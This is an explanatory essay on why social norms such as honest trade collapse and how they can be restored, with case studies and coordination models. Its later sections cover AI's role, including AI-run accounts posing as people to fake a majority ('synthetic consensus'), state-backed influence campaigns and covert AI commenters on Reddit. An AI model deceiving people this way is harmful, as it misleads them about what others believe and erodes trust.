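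Honest parents in the minority work harder to teach their children honesty in Bisin and Verdier's model, but give up in Tabellini's. Which model fits a real community better depends on what parents there want to pass on. Parents who want their children to keep a religious fast still have reason to teach it when nobody else fasts. In this example, however, people trade honestly only if others do, so an honest upbringing makes no difference to how a child behaves among cheats. People who have stopped following a rule are therefore more likely to stop supporting it if it is a social norm than if it is an unconditional moral rule.

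Values may also change in only part of a population. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) simulates people who copy the conduct, stated beliefs and preferences of those who are doing well. When cooperation requires a greater sacrifice, a uniform population can split into two groups that differ in how often they cooperate, what they believe about cooperation and how much they care about conforming. The old norm would then no longer be better for nearly everyone, and reassurance could not restore it in both groups.

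### The slave trade and mistrust

The best-known evidence that a disturbance can change attitudes for generations comes from Africa. By the end of the slave trade, people were in danger from those they knew as well as from raiders, so trusting a neighbour was risky. In the 1840s, a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken about 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

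Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, combined shipping records with a 2005 survey of about 21,700 people in 17 countries. People from ethnic groups that lost more members to the slave trade were less likely to trust their relatives, neighbours, local councils and other ethnic groups. The effect was modest. One standard deviation more exposure to the trade was associated with 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations less trust, and by their calculations the trade explains only about 1% of the variation in trust in neighbours.

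Groups that were already less trusting might have sold more slaves. To check this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, since traders took more slaves from groups nearer the sea. Africans who live further inland are more trusting today. In Asia and Europe, where there was no such trade, they found no clear link between distance from the coast and trust. This is good evidence that the slave trade caused at least part of the mistrust.

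People might still be mistrustful because the slave trade ruined local institutions and so made cheating easier where they live. Nunn and Wantchekon tried to separate this effect from that of inherited attitudes in three ways.

They first compared people who gave similar ratings of their local council's performance, honesty and willingness to listen. This cut the estimated effect on trust in the council by just under half, from 0.141 to 0.072 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Next, they allowed for how badly the trade had affected the other ethnic groups living nearby, since those groups might have become less trustworthy. The effect on trust in other groups hardly changed, falling from 0.104 to 0.102 when they compared people within the same town.

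The third test uses people who live outside their ancestors' homeland, on the same reasoning as for traders who change markets. Mistrust should depend on how many people slave traders took from the place where a person now lives if institutions were the main cause, and on how many they took from the person's ethnic group if attitudes were. Both mattered, but ancestry mattered at least twice as much as location.

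In *The lingering effects of the slave trade*, a blog post about an early draft, Blattman found the link with mistrust convincing but thought damaged institutions were a likelier cause than culture, and urged caution about the survey data. The test with movers answers much of the objection about institutions, but not all of it, because movers often live among others from their own group and may bring its informal institutions with them.

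Nunn and Wantchekon's study shows that attitudes can outlast the events that caused them by about a century, but it doesn't show that those attitudes are values. Mistrust is an expectation, and a child can inherit it without caring any less about honesty. Nunn and Wantchekon group norms, beliefs and values together as internal factors, and their tests can't separate them. They also suggest that the affected groups may be stuck in a low-trust equilibrium.

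### Honesty when there is no partner to fear

An anonymous test of honesty comes closer to measuring values, because people who cheat can't say that a partner would have cheated them. In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. They compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country in 2003, when the students were too young to have contributed to it. Students from countries with more rule-breaking were less honest on average.

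We would expect this if children who grow up among rule-breakers come to value honesty less. But the students' parents may have both broken the rules and taught their children to, in which case poor values came first. The students could also have grown up believing that everyone exaggerates in such situations, which would make a lie seem less serious.

Other experiments have found smaller or more complicated differences. *What Deters Crime?* reports a die task in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States in which people could earn more by lying about which side of the die they had chosen. Honest players would report the profitable side about half the time, and the actual rate ranged from 56% in Portugal to 60% in the United States. *Are Some Countries More Honest than Others?* (Andrighetto, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared how people in Sweden and Italy reported their income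 for tax. According to *Dishonest Behavior, from Theory to Practice*, average compliance was similar, but Italians more often fudged their figures, while Swedes were more often completely honest or completely dishonest. A country's level of corruption could therefore be a very poor guide to the values of individuals there.

### Decay from within and cultural drift

In all these cases something external, such as a famine or a fine, disturbs the norm. In *How institutions decay*, Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2024) argue that an organisation's rules and norms can also weaken with no outside cause. They draw on goal-framing theory, according to which people see a situation mainly in one of three ways: as a chance to feel good now, as a chance to gain something, or as a question of what they ought to do. The third is the weakest and gives way to the others unless something keeps reminding people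 of it. For example, hospital staff who joined to care for patients may gradually come to think mostly about getting through the shift.

Colleagues' behaviour is one such reminder, so decay can spread. Herzog and colleagues cite a study in which Indonesian civil servants were much less inclined to accept a hypothetical bribe if a colleague or superior had turned one down. They also describe "cultural slopes", in which people take one another's small deviations as a sign of what is normal. For example, staff gradually accepted greater risks before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986.

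Much of this resembles the way a norm unravels among people with different thresholds. The new element is that people may neglect a norm because they have stopped thinking about it, even though they still value it and trust one another. If so, reminding them what their work is for should improve their conduct, even if they learn nothing new about their colleagues. In a coordination failure, such a reminder alone should have little effect. Herzog and colleagues present a theory with illustrations, so how often organisations decay this way is unknown.

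The economist Robin Hanson offers a much broader account in *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks people are naturally selfish, lazy and short-sighted, and culture trains them to cooperate and invest in the future. Norms usually fit particular conditions, so rapid social and technological change makes them obsolete. In the past, competition between many cultures eliminated bad replacements. Hanson thinks there are now fewer distinct cultures and less competition between them, so norms drift towards whatever is easiest. As evidence, he says people work less, have fewer children, consume more entertainment and are less willing to die in war for their community.

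If Hanson's theory is right, many norms were lost because values changed, not because coordination failed. But his examples have other possible explanations. Richer people can afford more leisure than their grandparents could, even with the same values, which would be a change of circumstances. One reader objected that a change with a consistent direction is not really drift, and another that Hanson had not compared the theory with its rivals. The theory also does not fit well with the rise in trust in Germany, Sweden and several other rich countries, where social change has been fast too.

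### How long before lost expectations become lost values?

If parents stop teaching a norm that nobody follows, a coordination failure eventually becomes a change of values. At first, people would return to the norm if they expected others to, but later fewer of them want to. In the example based on Tabellini's model, the change takes one generation and begins when parents stop believing that their children will live among honest people. Parents who think the bad times will pass still have a reason to teach honesty.

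No study described here has followed a community from one stage to the other. The available evidence comes from disturbances of very different kinds.

| Disturbance | How long it lasted | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Day-care fine in Haifa | 12 weeks | Lateness had not fallen four weeks later |
| Famine among the Ik | About 2 years | Sharing returned within 50 years, and perhaps within 17 |
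| Division of Germany | 45 years | Differences in attitudes to government should take 20 to 40 years to disappear |
| Slave trade in Africa | Over 400 years | Trust was still lower about a century later |

The German estimate comes from a study by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln that Nunn and Wantchekon cite. East Germans were more favourable than West Germans to government intervention in the economy, and their views began to converge slowly after reunification. This is the best of these cases for judging speed because one population lived under two systems for a known period. It suggests that two generations are enough to change what people think is right, and that the change takes almost as long to fade. But attitudes to government may change faster or slower than honesty, and East Germans may have favoured intervention because they expected to benefit from it.

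Longer disturbances seem to have longer-lasting effects, though four cases can't establish a rule. A norm that collapsed five years ago probably still has most of its supporters, even if they have fallen silent like the witnesses in Mialon's model. After thirty years, many adults will never have seen people keep it. An anti-corruption reform that relies on officials' remaining scruples, for example, has a better chance while those who started work under the old norm are still in their jobs.

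## How can a lost norm be restored?

People who would still keep a lost norm if others did can restore it only if enough of them change together. In a market of 100 traders who meet at random and all give short weight, a trader profits from honesty only when more than two-thirds of their partners are honest, so at least 68 have to change at once. The other 32 then gain by becoming honest too.

Each of the 68 traders also needs a reason to expect the rest to stop cheating, such as a signed promise, a new reward or a date set by law. That reason has to be common knowledge, because a trader who doubts the others have heard of the plan will expect them to keep cheating.

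### Why persuading people one by one can fail

Suppose a campaigner speaks privately to all 100 traders, and each sincerely promises to give full weight as soon as enough others do. If every trader guesses that the campaigner has won over only half of the others, nobody changes. The campaigner could then tell each trader, again in private, that all the others have promised. But a trader who believes this may still wonder who else has heard it. If they think only 60% of the others have, they expect at most 60% to be honest, which is too few. A public meeting would remove this doubt, because everyone would see everyone else hear the news.

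*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) uses Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, early one Sunday in September 1967, to illustrate the problem. Even if every Swede had been convinced that the right was better, they could not have switched one driver at a time. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

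Telling people what others want may sometimes be enough to restore a norm. In an experiment published in 2020, David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy compared two explanations of why groups keep norms that make them worse off. A bad norm might persist because it is an equilibrium, even when people know one another's preferences, or it might persist only because they don't know them. The results favoured the second explanation, although strong social pressure also helped bad norms survive. This fits the earlier experiment in which a poll led five of six groups to abandon the colour they no longer wanted. Traders have more to lose than students in a laboratory if they act on a poll and the others don't, so they may want firmer assurance.

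### Does a temporary reward have a lasting effect?

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested whether money could get groups out of a bad equilibrium. Four students played the employees of a firm whose output depended on its least hard-working member, as in the minimum-effort game described earlier. Each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Every hour cost the employee 5 units of pay, and everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by the least hard-working member. Working ten more hours was therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three colleagues would do the same was above 5 divided by the bonus.

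| Bonus per hour | Chance needed that all three colleagues follow | Confidence needed in each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 94% |
| 8 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 36% | 71% |

After ten rounds with a bonus of 6, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 firms. The experimenters then raised the bonus in 38 of these. Ten rounds later, all four employees were working the full 40 hours in 15 firms, while 11 firms still had at least one employee working zero hours.

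Full effort was no more common after larger rises. It was reached by 8 of the 14 firms with the smaller rises and 7 of the 24 with the largest, even though employees need much less confidence in each other to work hard for a bonus of 14 than for a bonus of 8. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise worked mainly as a signal for employees to increase their effort together. When they only paused the game and announced the same bonus again, some employees tried harder for a few rounds, but the lowest effort within firms did not improve.

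Employees in these firms could see how hard each colleague had worked. Brandts and Cooper report that far fewer firms recovered in a related experiment that showed employees only the lowest effort. That makes sense, because when one of four employees makes no effort, everyone sees a zero even if the other three are trying hard.

The gain partly lasted. When the experimenters cut the bonus from 14 to 10, effort did not fall. When they cut it back to 6, average effort fell sharply, though not to its original level. Of the eight firms with effort above zero before this full cut, two stayed at 40 hours, two slipped and recovered, and four settled at a lower level. The firms that recovered were those in which the other employees kept working hard after someone slackened. A temporary reward can therefore restore a norm for good, but not reliably, since it did so in only four of these eight firms.

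Delay made recovery slightly harder. Firms that had spent twenty rounds at the low bonus responded to the rise at first, but their employees gave up sooner when colleagues were slow to follow. Talking to employees may also work better than paying them more. *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (2005) reached this conclusion from a later experiment in which the same economists let managers send messages to employees as well as change the bonus.

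### How large must a committed minority be?

People who keep a norm whatever others do can also begin to restore it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a whole group had settled on one name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

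Minorities of up to 21% failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25% to 31% all succeeded, winning over at least 72% of the others. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A minority this small can win because people judge by recent experience. Centola and colleagues estimate that their participants based their choices on roughly their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of partners use the new name, then about one time in 70, most of a person's last 12 partners will have used it. That person then switches, which makes others more likely to switch.

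Honest trade would be much harder to revive this way. A trader would have to meet at least nine honest partners out of 12, which happens about once in 2,500 times if a quarter of the market is honest. Confederates in the experiment also lost nothing by persisting, whereas three partners in four would cheat a committed honest trader. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and that people outside the laboratory may be attached to the old convention. They calculate that a bias towards it would raise the figure only slightly, but this must depend on how strong the bias is. Although the experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, it does little to show where the tipping point lies for a norm that puts people at a disadvantage when they keep it alone.

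### History and prominent people

A good example does more to restore a norm if everyone knows about it. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) presents a model in which each person deals with one member of the previous generation and one of the next, and chooses once, for life, whether to cooperate. People get only an unreliable clue about what their predecessor did. A few people are prominent, meaning that all later generations know how they acted.

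Suppose one trader in ten is always honest and one in ten always cheats. The rest are honest if they think the chance that their partners will be honest is at least 67% on average. In this average, the successor counts for 70% and the predecessor for 30%. The best possible clue is three times as likely to come from an honest predecessor as from a cheat, and the worst is three times as likely to come from a cheat. Prominent traders are very rare.

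| Trader | Chance that the predecessor was honest | Chance that the successor will be honest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best clue, after a prominent cheat | 25% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary, worst clue, after a prominent honest trader | 75% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Prominent, best clue, after a prominent cheat | 25% | 90% | 70.5% |

After a prominent cheat, people assume that nearly everyone cheats, so an ordinary trader doubts the predecessor even when the clue is as good as it can be. The trader also knows that the successor will be just as suspicious and won't recognise honesty. After a prominent honest trader, people explain away even the worst clue. Two markets with the same values and payoffs can therefore have opposite norms because of what one person did generations ago.

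A prominent trader can break a pattern of dishonesty by acting honestly, because the trader's successor will know for certain that they did. The successor will also know that all later traders will know this, and so can expect them to treat it as a fresh start. Acemoglu and Jackson show that people have less incentive to cooperate when only the next generation sees what they do.

Their main example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the World Cup trophy in 1995. This illustrates the model but doesn't test it. In the model, a leader's good example loses its effect over time when cooperation is riskier, because each generation is less sure than the last that its predecessor cooperated. A prominent cheat can also end a good norm in the same way that a prominent honest person restores one.

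### When a strict law backfires

A new law may fail if it requires too much change at once, even though it is as public as any leader's gesture. In the model in Acemoglu and Jackson's *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), the authorities detect few offences themselves and depend on people to report their partners. Only people who obey the law can safely report others. People also lose by dealing with a partner whose conduct differs from their own, and the loss grows with the square of the difference.

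Suppose traders customarily give 50 grams too little per kilo, and a new law allows a shortfall of only 10. A young trader who obeys the law differs by 40 grams from an older partner who follows the custom, and this mismatch causes a loss of 40², or 1,600. The older partner won't report a young trader who gives 50 grams too little, because the authorities would then force the young trader down to 10 and create the same mismatch. If the expected loss from inspectors is only 100, the whole new generation breaks the law.

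If the law had allowed 45 grams instead, young traders would have lost only 5², or 25, by obeying it, and they would have complied. The next generation could then move from 45 to 40, and the market would reach 10 in eight steps without widespread law-breaking. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that, under some conditions, an abrupt change makes everyone break the law at first and leaves some people breaking it permanently, while a gradual series of laws ending at the same limit achieves full compliance. They give the example of smoking, which governments banned in places such as restaurants and cinemas before they banned it in offices.

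Gradual change and moving together suit different norms. Small steps work when a halfway point is tolerable and people would resist the whole change at once. A single jump is better when people already want the change and being halfway is worse than either end, as it would have been if Sweden had moved lorries to the other side of the road a month before cars.

### The end of footbinding

For about a thousand years, Chinese parents crippled their daughters by binding their feet, mainly to secure them a proper marriage. Ending footbinding meant removing a harmful norm rather than restoring a lost one, but families faced the same difficulty as the traders. Some thought the practice useless but still felt obliged to follow it. China's Manchu rulers failed to abolish it in 1665 and again in 1847.

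In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. To see why both promises mattered, suppose parents value a daughter's marriage at 10 if her feet are natural and at 6 if they are bound, because of the pain and injury. A daughter with bound feet is sure to marry, so leaving her feet natural is better only if she would then have more than a 60% chance of marrying. That is very unlikely where only one family in twenty would accept her. But if 50 families make both promises and their children can marry one another, her chances are good whatever the rest of the country does. The pledge therefore lets families abandon footbinding once there are enough of them to form a workable marriage market, without waiting for most of the population to change.

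Larger societies against footbinding followed in 1895 and 1897, and one eventually had 300,000 members. They explained the harm in terms that made sense to Chinese families and told them that foreigners disapproved. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie argues that such a sudden end, after centuries of failed opposition, shows that families had been stuck in an inferior convention and that the campaign helped them abandon it.

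The pledges probably did less than this suggests. China had roughly 400 million people, so 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, 2017), which is based on interviews with elderly rural women, argues that binding kept young girls sitting at work like spinning, and that it died out when factory cloth made this work unprofitable. If so, changed circumstances ended the practice. Values may have changed too, since reformers after the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 saw ending footbinding as a way to strengthen China against foreign powers. A rapid local collapse is consistent with all three explanations. The pledges most convincingly explain how families who already wanted to stop could do so safely.

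Mackie proposed the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting in Africa. He later reported that villagers in Senegal had already invented such a pledge without having heard of his article, and that it was spreading to their neighbours. The method may not work everywhere. The theory behind it predicts that communities will divide into those that cut and those that don't, but the Sudanese communities that Efferson and colleagues studied did not divide this way.

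### Why did Hong Kong succeed where Kenya and Uganda failed?

By the early 1970s, bribery in Hong Kong's police was so organised that officers compared it to a bus, which they could get on or run alongside but should never stand in front of. In 1973 a senior officer, Peter Godber, fled to Britain while under investigation, and crowds demanded his return. In February 1974 the governor set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption, which was separate from the police and answered directly to him. Its staff investigated offences, advised departments on how to prevent bribery and urged the public to report it. Within about a year Godber was back in Hong Kong and in prison, which showed everyone that rank no longer protected an officer.

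The police version of the model in Acemoglu and Jackson's 2015 paper helps explain what such a campaign has to achieve. Suppose two corrupt partners can each collect bribes worth 10, a corrupt officer with an honest partner can collect only 4, and an honest officer gets 0.

| Expected punishment for corruption | Corrupt officer with a corrupt partner | Corrupt officer with an honest partner | Possible equilibria |
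|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Corruption only |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | Corruption or honesty |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Honesty only |

At a punishment of 2, officers gain from bribes whatever their colleagues do, so convincing them that their colleagues are honest won't stop them from taking bribes. Raising the punishment to 6 makes an honest force possible but doesn't create one, because officers with corrupt partners still gain from bribes. Reformers then have to raise the punishment above 10 or convince officers that their colleagues are changing. Once the force is honest, any punishment above 4 will keep it honest.

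Hong Kong before 1974 was probably closer to the first row, which would mean that honest policing was not yet an equilibrium. The commission had to change the officers' circumstances before it could change their expectations. The old system was also not strictly a coordination failure, because the public wanted it to end but the officers who profited from it did not.

In 1977 officers who feared prosecution for old offences protested, and some forced their way into the commission's offices. The governor responded with a partial amnesty for most offences committed before that year. People with something to hide have little reason to reform or to report others if doing so exposes them, so the amnesty could encourage both, even though it looked like a retreat. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model of law enforcement, an amnesty for offenders who report others greatly increases reporting. VoxEU's *How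 cooperation evolves*, a summary by the same economists, adds that an amnesty works only if people widely understand and believe it, since each person has to expect others to change as well.

Kenya and Uganda also created anti-corruption agencies and passed strict laws, with much less success. The political scientists Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell interviewed people in both countries and argued in 2013 that reformers had wrongly treated corruption as a problem of supervision, in which honest leaders or citizens need better ways to control dishonest officials. Where everyone expects corruption, the supervisors take part in it too, or see no point in resisting it alone, so new powers go unused or become another source of bribes. Their interviewees generally condemned corruption but saw little sense in being the only honest person.

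That is what we would expect in a coordination failure, but condemning corruption is easy, and leaders who grow rich from it may not want to end it. Hong Kong's governor was appointed by London and did not need the support of anyone who lived on bribes. This independence may explain the commission's success better than any of its methods, and it is the hardest part for other governments to copy. Hong Kong was also a small, increasingly rich city, so comparing it with two much larger and poorer countries can't show which difference mattered most.

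### Which remedies fail if values have changed?

If the traders' reluctance to cheat an honest partner has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5, doing so leaves them 0.5 better off, and most of the remedies above would fail. A public meeting would reveal that few people want to keep the norm, which could discourage those who still do. Traders would sign a pledge and break it. A temporary reward would work only until it ended, and a committed minority or an honest leader would be easy to cheat. A permanent fine of more than 0.5 per deal could still help, as could a change in what people value, though that may take a generation.

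Values rarely change in everyone at once, so whether a norm can be restored depends on how many people still hold the old ones. If 20 of the 100 traders have lost their scruples, the other 80 can restore honest trade among themselves, because about four in five of their partners will be honest. If 40 have lost them, a pledge by the other 60 will fail even if they all mean it, unless they can recognise one another and refuse to trade with anyone else.

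## How does AI change what people believe about one another's norms?

Honest trade can return only if most traders expect the others to be honest and know that the others expect it too. AI systems now affect these beliefs by summarising what groups think, editing the messages from which people judge one another, and posing as people who don't exist. Each use can make people's beliefs about others more or less accurate. Whether people learn the same thing together also matters, because a chatbot that reassures each trader privately, like the campaigner who spoke to traders one at a time, doesn't let them know that the others have been reassured too.

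### AI mediators in group discussion

Work on AI mediation largely starts from an experiment that Tessler and colleagues reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built a mediator, the Habermas Machine, from two language models. Members of a group wrote down their opinions on a political question. One model drafted statements for the whole group, and the other predicted how strongly members would endorse each one. Members then criticised a statement, and the mediator revised it.

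Just over 56% of the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after people simply shared their opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight.

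Everyone in the group reads the same statement, which helps create common knowledge. But a statement written to win endorsement may not show what people thought beforehand. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers a consensus among people's own positions from AI that generates one. Traders in a coordination failure already agree, so they need only the first kind. Traders who no longer object to cheating might politely approve a well-written statement about honesty and go on cheating. Giving minorities extra weight could also do harm by making an honest majority look smaller than it is.

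Later results are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 whether they had no AI or either of two styles of AI facilitation, and people felt about equally well heard in all three cases. An intermediary may add little when three people are already talking to one another, but it has more to offer a town of thousands, where nobody can listen to everyone.

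### Finding out what people really think

AI might also help locate pluralistic ignorance. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. On average, respondents underestimated the share of their compatriots who would give 1% of their income to fight climate change by 28.7 percentage points. The researchers asked four language models to predict what people in each country believed about their compatriots' willingness to give.

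The best model, a version of Claude, missed by an average of 4.6 points in test countries when it had full background data, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary statistical regression. With only the country's name, Claude missed by 7.6 points. The models did worse in poorer and less connected countries, where surveys are also scarcer.

Models like these could suggest where to run a campaign, but someone would still have to survey people. The two most accurate models did best when the researchers gave them the number of people willing to pay, which takes a survey to find out. The other two overweighted this figure and became less accurate. A trader deciding whether to risk dealing honestly also has more reason to trust a count of the neighbours' answers than a model's estimate of them.

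Publishing people's real opinions seems to help. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* describes a 2025 study in which accurate charts of opinion increased agreement between parties and willingness to act collectively. AI could make such charts cheaper to produce by sorting thousands of written answers. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked to chatbots that played either a member of their own party who disagreed with them or a member of the other party who agreed. Polarisation fell, but the conversations may not have made people's beliefs about the other party more accurate. If only one Republican in ten shares a Democrat's view, talking to a simulated Republican who does could make the Democrat's picture of Republicans less accurate.

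No trial has yet used AI to gather a group's real opinions about a norm and show them to everyone, then recorded what people did. The Riyadh experiment on women's work came close to this design but didn't use AI.

### What language models know about norms

People can also ask a chatbot what others consider acceptable, and the answers are usually accurate for Americans. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, that Americans had rated from 0 to 9 for appropriateness. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than the answers of any of the 555 participants. Three later models came closer than between 96% and 98.7% of participants. The comparison was slightly unfair because the models had to predict the average, while the participants gave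 their own judgements.

The models' mistakes were systematic, and different models tended to make the same ones. GPT-4.5 put reading in church at 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4. When a hundred people guess their neighbours' views separately, their errors partly cancel out, but if they all ask similar models, they are likely to share the same errors.

Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates of the differences between societies were less than half the measured size. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and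 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States.

Someone in an unusually strict society who relies on a chatbot may therefore conclude that their neighbours are less strict than they really are. Both studies used ratings from a single survey, so they don't show whether models' answers change when a norm does. Traders who consult a model trained mostly on older text might read that people still expect honesty long after they have stopped. That would be false, though it might help the market if enough traders believed it.

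### How a few fake accounts could end a norm

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate danger. Swarms are groups of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Older bots were easier to detect because they repeated one another. The paper warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly independent voices make a view look like the majority's.

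A false majority matters most where people comply only if others do. Someone who would never cheat can ignore it. Suppose that each of 100 traders will cheat once enough others do, and that the number required follows a bell curve around 25, with a standard deviation of 10. By Granovetter's rule, about one of them ends up cheating. Now suppose that invented traders boast online about giving short weight, and the real traders count them as colleagues.

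| Invented cheats | Real traders who end up cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 |
| 2 | about 2 |
| 3 | about 3 |
| 4 | nearly 100 |

The invented traders don't need to argue that cheating is right, and nobody's values change. Deleting their accounts afterwards doesn't help, because by then every trader can see 99 real cheats. Restoring honesty by the same trick would take a much bigger lie, since traders would have to believe that no more than 14 of the 100 were still cheating. They would probably discover the lie the next time they bought a bag of flour.

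The example assumes that traders judge one another by what they read rather than by the goods they weigh. Norms about what one may say in public are more easily affected by what people read than the norm of honest weight is, because people have to guess what a large audience thinks. In Pittsburgh, learning one fact about the local vote changed what people were willing to support openly.

### What fake accounts have achieved so far

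Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. Their main historical example is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns.

AI agents now run online influence campaigns. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of campaigns linked to China, Iran and two private Israeli firms, where agents handled every stage from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, told the newspaper that it had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research, that about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement.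 Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts, some posing as everyday Americans.

Other operators inflate the apparent popularity of a message. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that bots raised the view counts of fabricated posts before the American midterm elections. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) describes a network of 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which posted against AI and amplified posts by real Americans. Fact-checkers can do little about the amplification of real people's posts, because each post is genuine and only its apparent popularity is false. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) concludes that AI can raise the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that their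 effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

Experiments give clearer evidence that people respond to how many others seem to hold a view. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), researchers used anonymous comments to promote the second most popular opinion in a group, and in 70% of cases it changed places with the most popular one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but this resistance faded as AI agents made up more of the group. People were most willing to adopt the agents' expressions where they were least satisfied with the resulting consensus. So a majority may influence people even when they suspect it is artificial.

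A single bot seems to have much less influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 contributions on Reddit and gave most of the writers a symbolic award from an account that looked either human or openly automated. The awards did not make people more active, and awards that a bot described as given by lottery made them slightly less active. But an award is a compliment from one account and gives people no information about what most others do.

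AI accounts can also take part in a community for months before its members object. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on a Reddit debating forum over four months. Users and moderators protested only after the experiment had ended.

None of this shows that fake accounts have ended a norm outside the laboratory. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because once real people had copied the fake accounts, the decline would look like any other.

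### Real people who seem more extreme than they are

AI can also distort beliefs about others when nobody intends to deceive. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written.

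On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem friendlier, less angry and more alike. Writers disliked the idea of appearing more extreme, yet they preferred the AI's version 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. Warning another group of writers about the distortions made no reliable difference.

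These shifts are modest, but they affect what people infer from real neighbours' messages, so searching for fake accounts won't detect them. Readers could come to think that moderate people are rarer than they are. The experiment measured impressions of individual writers, so it doesn't show whether readers misjudged the public as a whole.

### Does suspicion spread to genuine messages?

Fakes could do further harm by making people doubt real evidence of good conduct. Suppose 90 of the 100 traders sign a public pledge to give full weight. A trader who believes every signature expects 90 honest colleagues, but one who suspects that 30% are forgeries expects only 63. That is below the 67 needed for honesty to pay, so the pledge fails even if every signature is real.

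Early experiments gave some reason to worry that AI would make people trust one another less. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes one from 2019, in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although humans had written every profile. In six experiments published in 2023, more than 4,600 people could not reliably tell AI-written descriptions from human ones. People are therefore likely to suspect honest writers about as often as fake ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. It adds that people penalise AI writing where they think some of the content comes from AI and some doesn't, as is the case on much of the internet.

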